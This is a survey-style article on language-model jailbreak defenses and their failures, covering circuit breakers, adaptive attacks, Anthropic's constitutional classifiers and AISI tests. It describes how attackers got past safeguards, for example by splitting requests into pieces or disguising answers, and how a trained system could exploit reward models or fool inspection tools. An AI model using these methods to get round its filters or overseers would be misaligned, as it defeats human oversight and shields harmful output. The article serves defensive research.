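In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences in one of the same models, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they pushed the model's internal activity away from refusal but kept its original chain of thought, it complied with 39% of the requests. With the same push, it complied with 70% when it had no chain of thought and 94% when it wrote a new one. When they used the new chains of thought without the push, it complied with 48%. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both its internal activity and the text it has written. This makes the model harder to manipulate through either one alone, but also gives attackers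 another target.

### Defenses aimed at a cause

The circuit-breaker defense of Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, rests on an explicit claim about mechanisms. There are countless ways to ask for a harmful answer, but the model presumably has to form similar internal representations whenever it writes one. Disrupting those representations should stop attacks that nobody has invented yet. For harmful text, the training therefore minimizes

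max(0, cos(new representation, original representation)),

which reaches zero when the new representation is at a right angle to the old one or points away from it. For ordinary text, a second term keeps the two representations close together.

Circuit breakers reportedly cut Llama-3-8B's average rate of harmful compliance from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine attacks and a test with no attack, with almost no loss of general ability. Cygnet, a version that combined circuit breakers with other controls, had a reported rate of 0.8%.

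Latent adversarial training also works inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats a model as an early part f and a later part g, so that a prompt x produces the output g(f(x)). During training, a gradient attack finds a small change δ to the values f passes to g, and the model learns to behave well when its output is g(f(x) + δ). This applies the method of Mądry and colleagues to a model's internal activity instead of an image's pixels. It also comes close to the "relaxed" adversarial training that Ziegler and colleagues hoped for, because it doesn't require finding a prompt that causes the failure.

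Both defenses soon did much worse in other people's tests. A month after the circuit-breaker paper, Schwinn (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024) made a few simple changes to one of its attacks and succeeded 100% of the time against both models he tested, where the circuit-breaker paper had reported 9.6% and 15.7%. The attack adjusts the numbers that represent the input tokens, which users of a chat service can't do, and Zou and colleagues had called it unrealistically strong.

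That objection does not apply to *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), for which Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers. The testers had only a chat window and at most 30 minutes per attempt, but they could hold a conversation instead of sending a single message. They succeeded on 70.4% of 240 harmful requests against Cygnet, although every attack on its text input in the original paper had a 0% success rate. They also attacked three open defenses: circuit breakers alone, latent adversarial training and a third method. Against these, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, and automated tests of similar defenses had reported success rates near zero. Successful attacks on the model with latent adversarial training took 17 minutes on average, the longest of the four.

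Li and colleagues warn against comparing human and automated results too exactly, because the setups differed. But Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than circuit breakers alone and did worse against people, a reversal that does not depend on the exact figures. A ranking based on automated attacks could therefore have led a developer to choose the wrong defense.

Newer defenses use the revised account of refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to have several refusal directions, so that if an attack suppresses one, the others can still produce a refusal. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) broke a jailbreak detector that relied on internal representations and built a replacement that measures activity along the refusal direction at each layer and looks for unusual patterns. Both ideas are sensible applications of what researchers have learned, but circuit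 breakers were too, and their early results also looked excellent.

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

The most extensive re-evaluation is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It argued that tests of language-model defenses had become worse than tests of image-classifier defenses were ten years earlier. Most papers either reused a fixed list of old jailbreaks or ran a standard automated attack without adapting it to the defense.

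The group chose 12 recent defenses and attacked each with whichever method seemed most promising. The automated methods were gradient search, reinforcement learning (which trains one language model to write attacks on another) and an evolutionary search that keeps and modifies the most successful prompts. The group also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. It tested only two defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten against prompt injection, although some of those are also meant to stop jailbreaks.

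| Type of defense | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Wording added to the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Additional training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Additional training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Additional training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
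| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

For most of these defenses, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign on a fixed set of attacks. On a subset of the tests, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time.

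The percentages are not comparable between defenses, because each test followed the original paper's setup. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A defense that fails here may still stop casual attackers, as they note about detectors.

"The Attacker Moves Second" groups circuit breakers with defenses trained on known attacks and attributes their failures to overfitting. That explanation doesn't fit circuit breakers very well, because Zou and colleagues targeted the representations behind harmful answers, which they considered independent of the attack used. Of the 12 defenses tested, circuit breakers come closest to targeting a cause inside the model, yet they failed completely. One possible reason is that a model can produce harmful answers through representations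 that the training didn't reach, just as KataGo could misjudge rings of stones that its training hadn't covered. The designers' incomplete knowledge of the mechanism helped them block the attacks they had in mind, but not the rest.

### Frontier models in 2026

The developers of the leading models have had three years to respond to the jailbreaks of 2023. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, starting with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and adding Fable 5.1 some months later. An open language model without safety training wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved. Five models from different companies judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of them found the reply harmful.

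| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Repeated rewriting after each refusal (partial test) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| Search through many rewordings, guided by the replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Fixed disguises have almost stopped working on these models. In 2023, encoding worked for 38% of the requests that Wei and colleagues put to Claude v1.3. The two tests differ in many ways, but the drop is too large for those differences to explain. It shows that developers can close known gaps in safety training. Anthropic could have trained against these well-known disguises, though, so their failure is not evidence that safety training now covers everything the models can understand.

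Weaker models may not have improved as much. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tried similar disguises on seven small open models. They counted 62% of the replies as at least partly harmful, but their automated judge rated only 7% clearly harmful. Nobody has properly checked the judge's ratings against human ratings.

The attacks that still work on the Anthropic models give the request a plausible context, such as professional research or fiction. They look more like cases of competing objectives than of mismatched generalization, since the request is easy to interpret and the context provides some reason to help. In about a fifth of the confirmed cases, the reply began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content anyway. As Qi and colleagues would have predicted, a refusal in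 the first sentence does not guarantee that the rest of the reply is safe.

About half of adaptive search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, and later steps added progressively fewer. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 partly because it more often returned no response. It responded to 56% of the attacks in the search and persuasion tests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that received a response, the search succeeded roughly 10% of the time against both models.

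These figures describe the models without the filters that companies add in products, including the classifiers that guard a few especially dangerous subjects. They could also be too low, because the judges saw only replies that an automated check had flagged. Skilled people might also have found more. No one has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of its higher rates.

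Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of adaptive search on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker would not explain. Over the same update, the success rate of a single persuasive rewording across all subjects rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Anthropic seems to have reduced one serious weakness while another grew, and an overall refusal rate could have hidden both changes.

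## Guarding one dangerous domain against universal jailbreaks

Franco's figures for Anthropic's models leave out the filters that the company runs around them in its products. The strictest of these filters covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject.

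### Why isolated answers matter less

Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker without scientific training who wants to carry out a long technical process. This person can't check the model's answers, so the answers have to be reliable. The process also raises many separate questions, and the model has to answer nearly all of them correctly and in specific detail. A universal jailbreak would give the attacker such answers, because it effectively removes the model's safeguards.

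They illustrate the argument with a simple calculation. If a process has N steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing it is

p^N.

They assume that p is 0.95 when the model gives a fully detailed answer and 0.5 when it gives half the detail. The best attacker in their tests got full answers to six questions out of ten. If a real attacker did as well and got half the detail on the rest, the average p would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.77. For a process with 50 steps, the chance of success would fall from 7.7% with an unguarded model to about two in a million, a reduction of roughly 36,000 times. (Sharma and colleagues simulated the process and give a median reduction of about 100,000 times.)

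Nearly all of this reduction comes from the number of steps. With five steps, the chance falls only from 77% to 27%. The calculation also assumes the attacker gets one try at each step, although Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people could recover from some errors by asking again. The argument is therefore strong for novices with long projects but weak for short projects or for experts missing a single piece.

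Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, objected to the criterion when Anthropic announced it. He thought a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic does not deny this in its reasoning, but it ranks such gaps below universal jailbreaks, which gives a defender with limited resources a reason to start with universal ones.

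### From written rules to filters

Anthropic's researchers first tried training the model itself to refuse the attacks that testers had found. The refusals did not carry over reliably from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to computer code. The researchers turned instead to classifiers, separate language models that judge whether a text is harmful.

The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and allow. The rules for chemical weapons block help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals but allow high-school chemistry and questions about common medicines. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

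A language model without safety training then writes questions in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers vary these examples with programs that translate, paraphrase and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless questions from contractors so that the classifiers do not learn to block everything near the forbidden subject. If the threat changes, they can edit the rules and generate new data instead of collecting examples by hand.

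The first version used two classifiers. An input filter checked the user's prompt, and it also learned to block prompts that set up a code with the model so that the answer would be impossible to understand without the question. After each token the model wrote, an output filter estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if that probability was too high.

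The system can't take back text that the user has already seen, nor does it resume an answer it has stopped. The training reflects this by gradually shifting to an estimate equal to the highest one so far:

pₜ = max over s ≤ t of σ(zₛ),

where zₛ is the filter's raw score at token s and σ converts it to a probability. In a check on 10,000 attacks, 1.17% produced harmful information before the output filter stopped them. The main automated test judged complete answers, so it did not count these leaks.

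### Testing the first version

The best-known results for the first version come from several systems. The earliest was a prototype that Anthropic opened to outside testers through HackerOne, which runs programs paying people to find security flaws. For a reward of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for one strategy that would get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions.

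None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained answers to more than six. But the prototype was too strict to use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Redwood's injury filter could be strict because the generator wrote another sentence whenever one was rejected, whereas a person whose harmless question is refused gets no answer.

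Many of the best reports exploited the grading. An automated grader compared each answer with a checklist of points from an unguarded model's answers. Testers could score well by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, or by getting a very long answer that happened to touch on many of the points. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented one apparent universal jailbreak, because the jailbreak depended on a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer.

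Anthropic then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computation, with smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless content. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, the latter too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The starting success rate was so high partly because the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. They had also prepared the attacks in advance, and people have often beaten defenses that did well in automated tests.

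In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

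The demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. Participants could see from the grader when an answer was detailed enough, which a real novice could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them. Even so, a skilled person found a universal jailbreak once the system was lenient enough for ordinary use, which corrected the impression left by the bounty program.

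### Two classes of attack

Later testing found more flaws. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report 13 "high-risk" flaws in their implementation of the first version. Each was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight, and testers needed 27 hours on average to find one.

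Cunningham and colleagues identified two classes of attack that Anthropic's filters had missed, rather than training the filters on these attacks one by one. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering them through a computer program, and has the model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

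Both classes exploited the separation between the two filters. The input filter checked the pieces before the model put them together, and the output filter checked the disguised answer without the prompt that explained the disguise. The researchers therefore replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the question. This should also help against disguises nobody has tried yet.

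They had found a failure mechanism behind many exploits. Their task was easier than repairing KataGo or designing circuit breakers, because much of the weakness came from how Anthropic had arranged its filters rather than from something hidden in a network's weights. They knew exactly what input each filter received and could change it directly.

Disguising a request also tends to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This offers some protection, since a novice could not tell which answers were wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that others might reduce accuracy less.

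### Making the filter cheap

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two filters it replaced. To save money, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it to check all conversations and pass on the suspicious ones, about 10%. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier alone.

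The final version goes further by using calculations that the guarded model has already done. A linear probe takes the model's internal activity at each token and computes

p = σ(W · ψ + b),

where ψ is a list of the activity values from all the layers, and W and b are numbers set in training. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe is therefore about 20,000 times cheaper.

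Training the probe was less simple because each example has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe has to give an estimate at every token. If a harmful conversation and a harmless one open with the same innocent sentence, ordinary training would push the estimate for that sentence toward 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. To avoid this, the researchers average the raw scores over 16 tokens and give each position a weight proportional to e^z, where z is its average score. A position that scores 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can therefore give the innocent opening a low estimate and still learn from the part where the harm appears.

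Earlier research had suggested that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal, and the probe puts that kind of signal to practical use. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the separate classifier, so the two work better together than either does alone. The final system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and uses a nearly equally weighted average of their scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

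Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says attackers will find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible for attackers who can reach the model only through a chat window or an API. But jailbreak strings can suppress the refusal direction in open models, so attackers can still affect internal activity.

### How much safer the second version is

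The table compares the designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Compute is relative to the first version's filters, and the last column is the share of ordinary traffic that each system refused.

| System | Compute | High-risk flaws found | Attack attempts | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
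| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and easy to verify. Anthropic puts the final system's added cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, to 0.05%, but this is measured against the 0.38% rate from a year earlier. The drop from the first version in the table is about a third, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

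The evidence about security is thinner because testers found so few flaws. If the final system had been no safer than the first version, they would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that testers find flaws independently. The three systems with exchange classifiers had eight flaws in total, compared with about 19 expected at the first version's rate. That is better evidence that judging the question and answer together helps, though some of the questions and payment rules also changed between tests. The further improvement from the probe might be due to chance.

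Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The program for the two-stage system without a probe had not produced one either, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. So a bounty program that ends without a universal jailbreak is evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find, not that none exist. Anthropic had also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which gave testers less reason to report partial successes.

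### Watching patterns across requests

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, presented an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for the first version of the classifiers. The institute thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough, because a system that judges each exchange separately cannot detect a long series of related attempts. It recommends that developers also monitor traffic for suspicious patterns across many requests.

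Before publishing the results, AISI shared them with Anthropic and with OpenAI, whose filter was also vulnerable. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures and are testing them with AISI. AISI notes that its attack took months to develop, whereas Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled people with less time. The result therefore does not refute the claim that the classifiers stop novices, but that claim could weaken if someone packaged such an attack for others to use.

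Other AISI tests also suggest that safeguards can delay attackers without stopping them. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection still varies between companies.

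### Wider filters in 2026

Anthropic changed both the scope and the goal of its filters when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. It now worried about well-resourced groups as well as novices, and its models had become better at practical scientific work. Fable 5 therefore passed most requests about biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. New classifiers did the same for cybersecurity requests.

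An outside bounty program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic reports both results in its discussion of cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence about the biology filters. The company said that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It therefore began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, as AISI had advised.

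The wide filters blocked a lot of harmless work. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution and retrained the biology classifier, a correction that was quick because the rules were written down. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly in everyday health questions and teaching. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, because legitimate research in these fields can look much like weapons work, and written rules could not remove that ambiguity.

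The jailbreak that caused the most trouble was not universal. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that both models returned on July 1.

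Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and all those tested could produce the same demonstration. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that the filters block as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. Anthropic and other companies have proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. The second of these four criteria, breadth, had defined success for the original classifiers.

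Not everyone accepts the company's categories. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Precise criteria help in such disputes, but outsiders have less reason to trust them when the developer both sets and applies them.

Later releases kept the same general arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, says that organizations doing beneficial research in these fields can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos.

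### Attackers and models outside the criterion

Some dangerous uses do not require a jailbreak. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months these classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. Her source is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). No bounty program would have revealed this gap, because testers attack a system with its filters on.

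The reasoning behind the criterion also assumes that the attacker is a novice. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, all involving scientists. Their research could have had legitimate aims, so these cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon. But a scientist can spot a wrong answer, fill in missing steps and present a request as ordinary research. Someone like that might need only a few answers, so the calculation with 50 steps is a poor guide to how much the filters would slow them down.

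The same is true wherever a single success is enough to cause harm. Someone breaking into a computer network may need only one working exploit, and one answer about self-harm can harm a person in crisis. A filter that stops most attempts still helps in these cases, but its developers cannot dismiss the remaining failures as isolated.

Progress in one subject also doesn't automatically carry over to others. Davies reports that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found only a weak relation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and attributes gains in resistance to developers' work on safeguards. Companies would have to repeat that work for each subject, and the rules would be harder to write for subjects such as fraud or harassment, where harm depends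 more on context.

Downloadable models are a more basic problem. Davies found them about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anthropic's filters work because they run on computers that the company controls, where it can also watch for repeated jailbreak attempts and suspend accounts. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can leave out the filters and the probe. That leaves only the safeguards in the weights, and removing the refusal direction from an open chat model takes little effort.

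## The arguments over what to study

Anthropic could rank universal jailbreaks above isolated ones because it had a product to protect and a particular attacker in mind. Many researchers have neither, so they first have to decide what their work is for. Researchers who have published arguments about what to study agree that most defenses have failed, but they draw different lessons from those failures.

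### Three reasons to work on robustness

Carlini's 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, separate three aims: general-purpose robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks. For a program that reads road signs, the first might mean coping with snow and dirt, the second with the most damaging picture anyone could construct, and the third with what vandals actually do to signs.

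He was most pessimistic about defending against the worst possible attack. He did not think difficulty alone explained the lack of progress. Cryptographers had developed a nearly perfect cipher in under six years, while machine-learning researchers, after more than six, kept publishing defenses "that are broken by undergrads". He did see progress in how people evaluate defenses and in certified defenses for ImageNet. He wrote that "we still have a chance!" against practical attacks, and he asked for more attacks and defenses on practical systems.

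Worst-case research is useful even where there is no attacker. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini points out that if someone trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, the model will not misbehave by chance either. This matters to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and worry about failures that no outsider causes.

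But he also advises these researchers to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one they could solve only by also solving adversarial examples. "Because if it is, you're going to lose," he told them. The two pieces of advice are compatible because researchers can use attacks to measure how bad a failure could be without relying on a safety plan that works only if every attack fails.

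### Training that works like an attack

Alignment researchers may find this advice hard to follow. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff worked on the KataGo attack, published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* in 2023. The paper argues that many plans for aligning advanced AI already contain an attacker.

These plans train a main system with the help of other models. A reward model, for example, learns from people's ratings to score the main system's answers, because people can't read them all. Training then looks for answers y that maximize

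r̂(y),

the reward model's score, although people want answers with a high r(y), their real quality. An answer with a high r̂ and a low r is an adversarial example against the reward model, and training rewards the main system for producing it. Nobody has to intend this. Reward models for text give some gibberish high scores, so developers add a penalty that keeps the main system close to its earlier behavior.

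FAR.AI judged each plan by whether the main system could exploit its helpers and whether it would have a reason to. It rated the risk high for reward models and for methods in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Imitating human examples seemed safer because it gives the main system little reason to fool anyone, but it limits the system to roughly human performance. Tools that only inspect the finished system also seemed safer, but a company is unlikely to scrap an expensive model after one failed inspection. If it adjusts the training and inspects again until the model passes, it may select a model that fools the tool.

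FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. By "solved" it meant only that no practical exploit could cause a catastrophe.

This low bar also suggests a reply to the argument, since a helper can make many mistakes and still be safe enough if none of them leads to disaster. FAR.AI imagines a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for arriving and subtracts 10 for a crash, but mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block when the car sees certain stickers. An attacker could use the stickers to delay the passengers but not to hurt them. The evidence from Go and image classifiers makes it likely that a main system under heavy training will find its helpers' mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about how many of those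 mistakes would be catastrophic.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

FAR.AI was most hopeful about plans that still work when a helper fails. It compared them to least privilege, the computer security rule of giving each program only the access it needs, so that a flaw in one program does limited damage. For example, a developer could keep the main system from querying the tools that inspect it, and use several tools that work in different ways.

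A developer could also return the main system to an earlier version from time to time and train it again with the current reward model. The reward model would then only have to avoid being exploited in the same way twice. If the two training runs led to different behavior, the first might have relied on an exploit. FAR.AI offers these as ideas to investigate and reports no experiments on them. It also warns that attacks often transfer, so several inspection tools could fail together.

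CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies a similar principle to prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send meeting notes to a colleague, and the notes contain a hidden instruction to send them to a stranger. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model reads the notes but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the steps, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks its rules before sending anything. Even if the hidden instruction fools the second model, it can't add a step to the program.

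An attacker can still make the second model return a false summary, and someone has to write the rules. The approach also works only when the harm comes from an action that software can block, not against a jailbreak in which the answer itself is harmful.

### Defending more than the model

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues agree that a decade of work on defenses has produced little beyond adversarial training, but they blame unrealistic threat models. Attack papers can assume almost any access to the model, while a defense has to protect an isolated model almost perfectly, even against attacks nobody has described yet. They counted 21 attack papers and 4 defense papers on model evasion at two leading security conferences in 2023.

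Their main example is an attack on software that flags hospital staff who open patient records without a good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra requests to hide an improper one. The attack assumes full access to the detection model, which a hospital's IT department would normally control. They estimate that even the weaker version requires accurate knowledge of about 25,000 record requests a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Anyone with enough access to carry out the attack could probably bypass the detector.

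Eykholt and colleagues recommend protecting the system around the model, and tested one way to do it. Building an adversarial image usually takes a series of nearly identical queries, so they added a monitor that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when two were too similar. Two standard attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had each succeeded in all 100 trials, but with the monitor running they succeeded before the alarm in only 7 and 13. The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands, though these came from test collections, and real users might send the same photo twice.

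When the attacker inserted 35 rounds of harmless images between steps, successes rose to 25 and 23, and with longer gaps nearly every attack succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the extra queries cost the attacker money and give the defender time to respond. This is true only if the attacker needs to send those queries. One of the two attacks uses gradients, and an attacker who can compute them probably has a copy of the model and can prepare the attack where no monitor is running. Others could send ordinary images, train a substitute model on the answers, and rely on attacks against the substitute also working on the original, as the paper acknowledges. Carlini, who coauthored an early detector of this kind, illustrates the idea in his slides but writes that he doesn't believe it works.

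Eykholt and colleagues also complain that reviewers have become too suspicious. They quote one who dismissed a defense in 2020 as "merely a clever version of gradient masking" without producing an attack. The suspicion was reasonable, though hard on the defense's designers, because so many earlier defenses had failed through gradient masking. The paper argues more convincingly for defending a system at several points, since testing the model alone misses the protection from monitoring and account suspensions.

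### Separating security from science

Layered defenses make research harder, according to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), because as systems become more complicated and secretive, outsiders can no longer test them rigorously. The paper argues that language models have made the whole field harder, in part because attacks are harder to define. For instance, a user may get a model to repeat harmful text, but this reveals no meaningful weakness, and there is no standard rule for excluding such cases. Scoring is also unreliable because another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful, and a defense that used the same judge as its filter would get a perfect score by definition.

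Rando and colleagues want each paper to declare whether it serves real-world security or scientific understanding. They accept a vaguely defined problem in a security paper if the potential harm is clear and immediate, but they think a scientific paper should choose a formal, well-defined sub-problem, as researchers did when they limited how much an attacker could change an image's pixels. They see little hope for vaguer problems if nobody can make progress on the well-defined ones.

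They also discuss four opposing views. One is that the field has finally begun to work on real problems, rather than run into harder ones. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, while a model should never explain how to build a bomb. They reply that "never" is hard to define and test because a user can split a harmful request into harmless questions.

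The other two views are that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough, and that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that layers prevent rigorous testing and that worst-case security has barely improved. Later evidence supports both views more than they expected. The time that the AI Security Institute's experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold, which is an improvement against skilled attackers, not just on typical inputs. This is clear progress for security, but it is harder to use as science because outsiders can't tell which safeguard made the difference.

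### Simpler targets for attacks

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, by Leo Schwinn and others, appeared the same month and makes more specific proposals. It recommends studying open models, which anyone can test again later, and narrow kinds of harm that are easy to recognize. For example, checking whether an answer contains a slur is much easier than judging whether it is harmful.

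It also suggests training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, then challenging attackers to get the key. Success would be unmistakable. This test would replace a check used for image defenses, which confirms that an attack succeeds once its limits are removed. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so a failure could mean either a robust model or a weak attack. The hidden trigger removes that doubt because testers know that at least one prompt works. Planted faults serve a similar purpose in tests of interpretability tools.

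The trigger would have to be hard to find in the same way real jailbreaks are, so designing it would require some knowledge of how they work. If it were five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10^25 possibilities. Unless the model's output changed measurably as an attacker got closer, the attacker could find the trigger only by luck, and the test would not measure skill at finding jailbreaks.

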